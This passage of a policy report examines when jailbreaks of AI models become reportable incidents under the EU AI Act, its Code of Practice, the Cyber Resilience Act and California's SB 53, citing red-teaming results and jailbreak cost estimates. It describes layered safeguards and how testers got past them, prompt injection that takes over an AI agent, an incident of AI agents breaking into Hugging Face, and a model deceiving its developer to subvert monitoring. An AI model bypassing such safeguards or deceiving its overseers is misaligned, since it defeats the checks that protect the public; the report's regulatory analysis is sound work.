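# When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident under AI laws

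## What a jailbreak is and what a reporting duty consists of

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, meaning the training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring its developer uses to try to stop harmful use. Several governments now require AI developers to notify them of certain safety events, and a jailbreak can lead to one. The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty, as do laws in California, New York and Illinois. Whether a particular jailbreak triggers any of these duties depends on where it works, what someone does with it and what damage follows.

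Reporting duties are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can do a wide range of tasks). The California and New York texts were still bills. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements.

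### Safeguards and what it means to get past them

Safeguards usually come in layers. In April 2026, OpenAI described a typical set in GPT-5.5's system card, a document that sets out a model's tests and protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for things like malware and stolen credentials. A fast classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories, picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower monitoring model then checks the replies and blocks the high-risk ones. Accounts that cross risk thresholds go to automated review and sometimes to a human, who can restrict or ban them. Only users who have verified their identity can use the most sensitive abilities.

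Developers look for gaps in these protections by red-teaming, in which their own staff or invited outsiders deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. What a red-teamer has achieved depends on which layer they defeated. In the biological tests of GPT-5.5, experts got the model itself to fail after sustained effort, but the classifier behind it identified the serious cases.

OpenAI's figures for the next model, GPT-5.6, show how much the two results can differ. OpenAI took the best jailbreak its automated search had found and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking layers off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was zero. A law that refers to "bypassing safeguards"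 without specifying which ones could cover all of these results or only the 10.0% result.

A jailbreak can be universal, meaning that one technique works across many different harmful requests, or narrow, meaning that it works on only one or a few. OpenAI is less worried about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange gets worse results and has to put in rapidly increasing effort. This argument is weaker where a single answer could do the damage, and OpenAI makes it only for cyber misuse.

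Testers disagree on how much an attack must do to count as universal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a stricter test, under which the attack had to draw answers to all eight target queries in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attack that got seven such answers out of eight would be universal by FAR.AI's rule but not by Anthropic's. Research groups can tolerate this difference, but a law that required reporting of universal jailbreaks would need its own definition of the term.

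### From discovery to harm

A jailbreak can pass through four stages on the way to causing damage, and the laws differ mainly in the stage at which they require a report.

1. Discovery: someone finds a bypass in testing.
2. Exposure: the bypass works on a model that the developer has released.
3. Misuse: someone uses the bypass to try to do harm.
4. Harm: the harm occurs.

Most findings never leave the discovery stage. In late October 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer classifiers disabled rarely refused the requests in one of the group's misuse tests. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every request on that test. OpenAI released the model on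 November 17. Strictly, this was a weakness in one layer rather than a jailbreak, but developers handle jailbreaks found before release in much the same way.

Discovery can be hard to distinguish from exposure. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final setup stopped the attack because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI therefore released the model without outside confirmation that the jailbreak no longer worked. The case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is clearer. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the model was already public when researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke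 it.

A bypass is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker could use, until someone tries to do harm with it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for instance when an attacker uses a jailbroken model against a hospital network and the hospital's defenses hold. Wei and Heim similarly separate "issues", which are conditions of a system, from "incidents", which are events, and they count both near misses and harmful events as incidents. On their scheme, discovery and exposure are issues, and misuse is an incident even if it causes no harm.

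The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "hazard" differently from Wei and Heim in its monitor, which collects and classifies news reports about AI. The monitor labels its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) an "AI Hazard" because the harm was plausible but had not happened, according to an AI-generated explanation on the page. By that reasoning, a failed attack with a jailbroken model might well be a hazard too, whereas Wei and Heim would call it an incident. The entry also concerns the release of a capable model rather than a particular flaw in it, while Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition inside the system.

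As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI "incident", and they did not present their own as ready for use in a law. They also excluded security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system. A jailbreak is hard to classify because it is first an attack on the system and can later lead to harm caused with the system. A developer might reasonably send the attack to its security team and the harm to its safety team, and two agencies might each think the other should receive the report.

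### The parts of a reporting duty

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, to identify the choices that designers of such systems must make. Seven of those choices matter most for a legal duty on AI developers.

- Who has to report. A law may bind only the developers of the most capable models, or also the companies that build products on them. Outside researchers find many jailbreaks, and a duty on developers does not reach them.
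- Which event counts. The law has to name the kinds of harm it covers and say whether a report is due before any harm has happened.
- How closely the model must have caused the harm. After a jailbreak there is always a human attacker between the model and the victim. A test of direct causation may exclude cases that a looser one, such as "contributed to", would include.
- What the developer must know. The duty may begin with a suspicion, with reasonable grounds to believe, or only with confirmation. A developer can see the prompts and the replies on its own service but often has no view of what the user did next.
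- The deadline, and the moment from which it runs. If the clock starts at the event itself, it may run out before the developer has heard of the jailbreak, let alone reproduced it.
- Who receives the report. It may be a regulator with the power to fine, or an agency that only gathers information.
- Who else may read it. A useful report on a jailbreak may have to explain how to carry it out, so a leak or a public-records request could spread the method.

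These choices depend on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes, learning from past events and holding companies accountable for them. They found few systems that do both, because the two purposes require opposite designs. People report less freely to an agency that may fine them for what they report. American aviation deals with this partly by keeping separate channels. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

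Aviation also shows the value of collecting reports from more than one party. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Knowledge of AI jailbreaks is also spread across many parties, but the channels for reporting them are poorer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the company concerned, although the company can usually fix the problem once it knows. If so, even a strict reporting duty on developers will miss the jailbreaks they never learn about.

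### Why a duty to report every jailbreak would not work

The simplest rule, reporting every jailbreak, would require too many reports, even from a careful developer. The best defensive result on record illustrates the problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) describes over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against a new set of safeguards. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability, and CNAS notes that narrow jailbreaks still turned up. Under a rule with no threshold, Anthropic would have had to send a government reports on a test it had good reason to regard as a success.

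Other tests have gone worse for the defenders. Speaking for UK AISI in December 2025, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model could still be jailbroken, although for some the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also depends heavily on the subject of the request. On one model, Davies said, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers protect the areas they fear most more heavily than others, so a rule that covered every kind of forbidden answer would draw most of its reports from the areas where a bypass is easiest.

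UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Three months later, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, even though OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for them and had four private firms testing for more than a month. Unlike a criminal, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt, so their times don't reliably indicate how long an outside attacker would need. The results do show that a skilled team with good access can expect to find a universal jailbreak.

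In July 2026, FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four models and estimated the average cost for an attacker using its tools to find one universal jailbreak. The attacks were 1,000 random combinations of known building blocks and 500 guided by experts, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all the domains tested; $24 for cyber alone |
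| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because a search that finds no successful attacks can show only that they are rare. FAR.AI adds that it held some attacks back and that a skilled attacker would do better than its headline figures, for some models by a factor of ten. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the same model, GPT-5.6, in every round. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI based its cost estimate on random search, while UK AISI's experts adapted their attacks to what they saw of the safeguards.

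*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models. A duty to report each one would have required hundreds of filings for two products from a single study. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost $58 each on average, so a researcher with $5,800 could expect to find about a hundred more, many of them probably close variants of one another. A law that required a report of each jailbreak would have to settle whether a hundred variants count as one jailbreak or a hundred, which nobody has yet done.

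Newer models are harder to jailbreak, though progress is uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for other safeguards to catch. GPT-6.2 followed two months later, and OpenAI had to adjust its models' refusal thresholds after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this passage from the system card and judges the problem only partly fixed.

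Much of this is ordinary maintenance. By September 2025, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes in enforcement and further training of classifiers. OpenAI also keeps the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and tests new models against them, as it explained for GPT-6 Astra.

A regulator would also learn very little from being told only that a jailbreak exists. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. According to CNAS, this is because a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly. A regulator would need to know how much the jailbreak adds to the tools and information already available to an attacker, how many people can use it, and whether anyone has used it.

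Limiting the duty to universal jailbreaks would reduce the number of reports, but it would still have covered the jailbreaks from every round of UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6, most of which a developer would want to fix quietly before release. A workable duty therefore needs a further threshold. It can apply only once someone misuses the jailbreak or harm follows, or it can apply earlier but only to jailbreaks above a certain severity, which requires a scale that developers and regulators both accept.

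## The EU AI Act: serious incidents and updates to the Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report harm, so a jailbreak that has harmed nobody usually doesn't have to be reported. Some developers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to update the Model Report, their written case for a model's safety, once they have good reason to think that case no longer holds. A jailbreak can give them that reason before anyone has misused it.

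### Who has to report, and since when

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a developer must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose AI models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

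Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also add a model by its own decision. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's part on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that these duties would reach only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

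Article 55 does not require a researcher who finds a jailbreak to report it to the AI Office. A company that builds a product on someone else's model does not have to report it either, unless the company changes the model so much that the Commission treats the company itself as a developer.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models placed on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In the Commission's view, a model's life starts with the large training run that gives it its basic abilities, and every later version by the same developer is still the same model. A jailbreak of a test version therefore concerns the model that customers later use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for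 research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made the scope of that exemption a practical question.

### The harms that count

The definition of a serious incident is point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of terms in the Commission's online edition of the Act. An incident with an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

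- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The wording refers to an AI system, meaning roughly the finished product, such as a chatbot, while Article 55 is about the model inside it. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same list to an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court would probably agree with the Commission, because the duty in Article 55 would have no effect if no model could ever have a serious incident.

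The individual harms are less clearly defined. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticized this. Harm to health must be "serious", but the Act doesn't define how serious. The Code specifies that the harm can be mental as well as physical, which matters when a user talks a chatbot into encouraging self-harm.

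A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to plant ransomware in a power company's network, and engineers restore the supply from backups three days later. The disruption is certainly serious but probably not irreversible. If the three lost days were enough to make it irreversible, every disruption would be irreversible and the word would add nothing. Many cyberattacks on infrastructure may therefore fall outside this part of the list and count as serious incidents only if they cause death, serious illness or sufficiently serious property damage.

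The harm to fundamental rights has no such qualifier. Any infringement of the relevant obligations appears to be enough, however small, and the text does not specify whose obligations they must be. For example, if an attacker uses a jailbroken model to steal a clinic's patient records and publishes them, the attacker has very likely broken EU data protection law, and the clinic may have broken it too. Read literally, the definition covers this even if the number of patients is small. A court might well read it more narrowly, because the other harms on the list all have to be serious. Until one does, a jailbreak could most easily become a serious incident through this harm.

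### How closely the model must have caused the harm

The word "indirectly" allows for cases in which an attacker uses a jailbroken model to harm someone. The Code supports this reading by requiring a signatory to analyze the root cause of a serious incident, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The drafters evidently expected some incidents to start with someone bypassing a safeguard.

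It is unclear how much the model must have contributed. For example, an attacker might use a jailbroken model to polish one phishing email in a campaign that would have worked anyway. "Leads to" suggests that the model must have made some difference, but the Act has no test of uplift, meaning what the jailbreak gave the attacker beyond tools they already had. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems (European Commission, 2025) covers causation but expressly excludes incidents involving models with systemic risk, so the developers of those models have no official test.

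A jailbreak is better regarded as a malfunction, even though the model did what the user asked, because the safeguards are part of what the developer supplied and they failed. Someone who rejects that view would still have trouble denying that a harmful attack carried out with the model was an "incident".

### A jailbreak at each stage

A jailbreak found in testing is not a serious incident. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 caused no deaths or disruption, so it was not reportable under the definition alone.

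A bypass that works on a released model is not a serious incident either if it has not yet led to harm, even though millions of people may be able to use it. The legislators probably left likely harm out of the definition deliberately, because they included it in point 61 of the same article, which defines a "widespread infringement" to include conduct that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people in several member states. It would therefore be difficult to win an argument that a dangerous enough risk already counts as an incident.

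Failed misuse usually does not count as a serious incident either. The Code treats a failed attack as a near miss, meaning that a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

The exception is misuse that is harmful as soon as it succeeds. If someone bypasses an image generator's safeguards and makes a sexual picture of a real person, the harm to that person's rights does not depend on any later attack. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to address this case. Since December 2, 2026, the amended Act has banned companies from putting on the market AI systems whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent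 it and to correct observed or reported misuse. Under an explanatory recital, getting around the safeguards counts as misuse.

For these two kinds of content, a developer must fix any jailbreak it learns of, even if no particular victim has come forward. The fix need only be reasonable for the system in question, so a company that has released a model for download and can no longer change the copies has to do less. The rule doesn't require developers to report the jailbreak. But a developer that leaves a known jailbreak unfixed may break the ban, which exists to protect dignity and privacy, and that breach could be the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations that makes the event a serious incident.

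Once a listed harm has occurred, the developer must report it if the model was involved closely enough. In practice, the developer has difficulty finding out about the harm because it sees the conversation with the model but not the damage to the victim.

### What signatories must report, and by when

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, "without undue delay" means within a set number of days, which depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to.

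| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

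Providers have five times as long to report a death as a disruption, so the deadlines do not follow the severity of the harm. This is probably because authorities can still limit a disruption that is spreading.

Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

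If the duty to report begins only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer could benefit from not looking. The Code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems. It also suggests bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), monitoring public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use, and gathering information on people who break the usage rules. Even with these measures, a developer may not connect a break-in to a company's network with a conversation on the developer's own servers three weeks earlier.

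The initial report covers seven matters:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material exists on the model's part in it
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer can wait to submit its root-cause analysis, the inputs that the attacker used, details of any bypass of safeguards, and patterns from its monitoring, such as data on earlier near misses. This is sensible, because reproducing a jailbreak can take longer than two days. But the AI Office may therefore learn of a blackout well before it learns how the attacker got past the model's safeguards.

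While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved only when the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks from the model. A developer that cannot close the bypass or otherwise reduce the risk should therefore expect to keep sending these updates.

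*Example: a jailbroken model and a damaged water plant*

*An attacker uses a jailbroken model to damage a water plant's control system beyond repair on March 1. On March 20, the police tell the developer that its model was involved. The initial report is due by March 22. The developer sends it that day, so the first update is due by April 19. If the developer finishes its corrective measures on May 10, it has until July 9 to send the final report.*

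When several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may include them in the report on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadline. A hundred thefts using one technique might need only one report, although the Code doesn't specify how similar the incidents must be. Signatories also accept that they can't reconstruct an incident entirely after the fact, because relevant records may have been lost or overwritten. They therefore commit to tracking relevant information in advance and keeping it for at least five years, which may include information about jailbreaks that nobody has to report.

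Companies submit reports through EU SEND, an online platform that protects the reports' confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has also published a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk. It does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report, but it does not promise them immunity, since the AI Office that reads the report can also start the process that leads to a fine.

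### Developers that have not signed the Code

Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. A developer that has not signed must report "without undue delay" and work out for itself what that means. The Code's two-day and five-day limits do not apply to it directly, but if it took a month to report a blackout, it would still look slow by comparison.

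The European Commission also expects companies that have not signed the Code to tell the AI Office what they have done to comply and why it is enough, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's one by one. These companies may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine in view of the commitments they have carried out. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these advantages for the subjects in that chapter.

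The Commission could once have made the Code general law by approving it through an implementing act, a type of binding decision that would have given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power in July 2026. According to its recitals, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give a company that follows them a legal presumption of compliance. The deadlines in days will therefore stay voluntary unless the EU changes the Act or puts them into another binding instrument. Even for a signatory, a late report is not automatically illegal. The Commission would have to show that the delay also broke Article 55, though missing a deadline the company had accepted would be good evidence.

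### Whether a jailbreak can be a cybersecurity breach

The Act's list of harms doesn't include serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. The deadline fits the European Commission's interpretation, in its guidelines, that the reporting duty "covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The examples are cyberattacks and the removal of the model's parameters, by an outsider or by the model itself. Developers must report these breaches even if they cause none of the listed harms, such as death or loss of property. If a jailbreak were such a breach, developers would have to report it much earlier than the definition in Article 3 implies.

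There is a reasonable argument that it could be. A jailbreak is an attack, and it is related to the model. The guidelines base their interpretation partly on the developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which a jailbreak directly affects, as well as on the duty to keep the model secure. Recital 115 of the Act includes the circumvention of safety measures among the matters that cybersecurity protection should take into account.

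The arguments against counting an ordinary jailbreak as a breach are stronger. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot typically has a normal account and gets answers that the developer wanted to withhold, unlike someone who steals model weights they had no right to hold. The Code names jailbreaking under the safety mitigations in Commitment 5 and reserves the security mitigations in Commitment 6 for unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. A breach is also an event, and a weakness that a tester finds and reports has not yet been used to breach anything. Finally, if every reliable jailbreak were a breach, hundreds of them would have to be excluded as not "serious", with no scale for judging seriousness.

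Some jailbreaks give the attacker more than forbidden answers. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over other customers' files or run commands on the developer's servers causes a breach in the ordinary sense, and it should not matter that the attack started in a chat window.

In the other, an attacker uses a jailbroken model to break into somebody else's network. The guidelines refer to breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, which more naturally means attacks on the developer. The Code is broader because it covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to, which would include a hacked bank. However, the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's, and its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention breaches. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in is not reportable if it causes none of the harms listed in the Act. Reporting would be safer than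 relying on that argument, since the Commission will base its enforcement on its own guidelines and the signatory has agreed to the five-day deadline.

### Updating the Model Report before harm occurs

Signatories also write a Model Report, in which they explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside testers, subject to confidentiality. The tests must examine whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaking and how far people have already got around them.

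Signatories should therefore tell the AI Office about a pre-release jailbreak in the Model Report if it is relevant to the systemic risks. The rules on incidents alone would not have entitled the AI Office to hear about the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Commitment 7 would require a signatory in OpenAI's position to describe such a result, including any doubt about whether its later fixes worked.

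For a jailbreak that appears after release, the important provision is Measure 7.6. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives examples of such grounds, and three of them can apply to a jailbreak:

- One of the conditions has come true under which, by the developer's own account in the Model Report, the justification would fail.
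- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- Something suggests that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

Whether a bypass meets the test depends heavily on what the developer wrote in the Model Report. Suppose the developer accepted the risk of biological misuse because weeks of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. If an outsider then finds one that draws out detailed answers, the justification loses its main support and the developer has to update the report. Suppose instead that the developer assumed, as OpenAI does, that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and relied on monitoring and account bans to stop people who used them. The same discovery would then change much less, unless the monitoring also missed the jailbreak.

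The Code pushes developers toward the more cautious kind of justification by requiring them to leave a safety margin for people circumventing the safeguards when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A good Model Report therefore already allows for some jailbreaks, so narrow ones will rarely require an update. However, developers have an incentive to describe the conditions for failure vaguely, because this can reduce the number of updates they have to make later, and only the AI Office is in a position to object.

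The duty also covers near misses. A failed attack with a jailbroken model easily fits the Code's definition. If a bypass works on a public model but nobody has yet abused it, it might also fit, because the definition's phrase "could have" is loose. A finding on an unreleased version that only testers can reach is not a near miss in any useful sense. The example in Measure 7.6 also extends to similar models, so a near miss at one company can require another to re-examine its own safety case. The near miss need not be grave, but a trivial one would fail the general test because it would not materially undermine the safety case.

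If a jailbreak defeats a safeguard on which the justification depended, the signatory must tell the AI Office, even if no one has been harmed. Fixing the flaw quickly does not obviously remove this obligation, because the obligation depends on whether the justification has been undermined. A jailbreak that the original tests missed casts doubt on those tests as well as on the safeguard.

The update process is slow, however. An update "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the grounds for it. It is based on a full reassessment of the model's risks, and under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Once the developer has approved the new version internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. With a few days for approval, the whole process takes more than five weeks, though a developer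 can go faster by reusing the parts of the old assessment that are still sound. The Code also allows a developer acting in good faith to deliver an update up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay, but that allowance is meant to help bring a model to market and is poorly suited to an unexpected bypass.

The AI Office could therefore hear within two days about a jailbreak that helped to wreck a power station, and only after a month or more about one that could wreck a power station but has not yet done so. In the meantime, if the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model before carrying on. The Code does not require it to tell the AI Office first. A stricter rule applies to deliberate changes to a model, where the developer must finish updating the Model Report before it releases the change. A repair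 would not normally fall under that rule, since the reason for the update is the jailbreak. Applying the rule to repairs would make little sense, because the developer would have to leave the vulnerability open until it finished the paperwork.

Signatories must also reassess their Framework, the company-wide document on how they manage these risks. This duty applies when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined, for example because safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". That example fits a serious jailbreak better than anything in Measure 7.6. But the AI Office receives only the Framework and its updates, within five business days of approval, so it may never learn of a reassessment that ends without changes.

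Developers that have not signed the Code of Practice have no Model Report to update. Article 55 still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission also expects "proactive reporting" from them, but the guidelines are non-binding, so this expectation is not a duty. If such a company did not report a dangerous bypass that had caused no harm, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to deal with the risk, rather than that it had failed to report it.

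### High-risk systems and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in certain products, to report serious incidents. It uses the same definition of a serious incident. The duty might cover a recruiter's chatbot that leaked applicants' private data after a jailbreak. Providers normally report to a national authority, but if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, most such reports go to the AI Office under the Digital Omnibus.

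According to the European Union's *Article 73*, the duty to report serious incidents came into force on August 2, 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. The Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 is formally in force but applies to almost nothing.

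In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 with a reporting template and asked for comments (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The guidance may eventually influence how people read the shared definition, but it does not govern general-purpose models.

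The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, sets much shorter deadlines. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

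This law covers products and any remote data processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface is a service, which the law generally doesn't cover. But a phone app that sends every question to the developer's hosted model is a product, and the hosted model appears to be part of its remote data processing. The law could therefore cover the same model for some customers but not others.

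Even then, a jailbreak has to be an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a flaw in a system without the system owner's permission. This poorly describes someone who gets forbidden text out of a chatbot through their own account, although one could argue that the developer owns the servers and never gave permission. It is a much better description of an attack in which hidden instructions in a web page take over the AI agent on another person's laptop. On the most defensible reading, the Cyber Resilience Act covers some attacks on apps that rely on a hosted model, but not the typical jailbreak. The Digital Omnibus does not change the relationship between the two laws. Systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements for high-risk AI, but this concerns product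 design and does not let a report under one law replace a report under the other.

### The Commission's powers and the fines

Developers' duties under Article 55 took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

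The European Commission announced in advance that it would use fines against companies that were "not fully compliant on that date". A developer that should have reported an incident from the spring of 2026, and still had not done so in August, can therefore probably be fined. The guidelines otherwise promise a collaborative, staged and proportionate approach. For jailbreaks, the power to test models matters at least as much as the fines, because the AI Office can look for weaknesses itself without waiting for a company to disclose them.

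The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over most products whose model and system come from the same company, including the best-known chatbots. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. It can enforce its decisions with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For these products, it also enforces the ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Breaking that ban carries a maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. A developer that ignores a known jailbreak of its image generator could face this fine, which is more than twice the maximum for failing to report a death.

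## California's SB 53: critical safety incidents

California, like the EU, usually requires developers to report a jailbreak only if it leads to harm, but California's threshold is much higher. If a criminal misuses a jailbroken model, the developer generally doesn't have to report it unless more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047.

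### The definitions

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it happens in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

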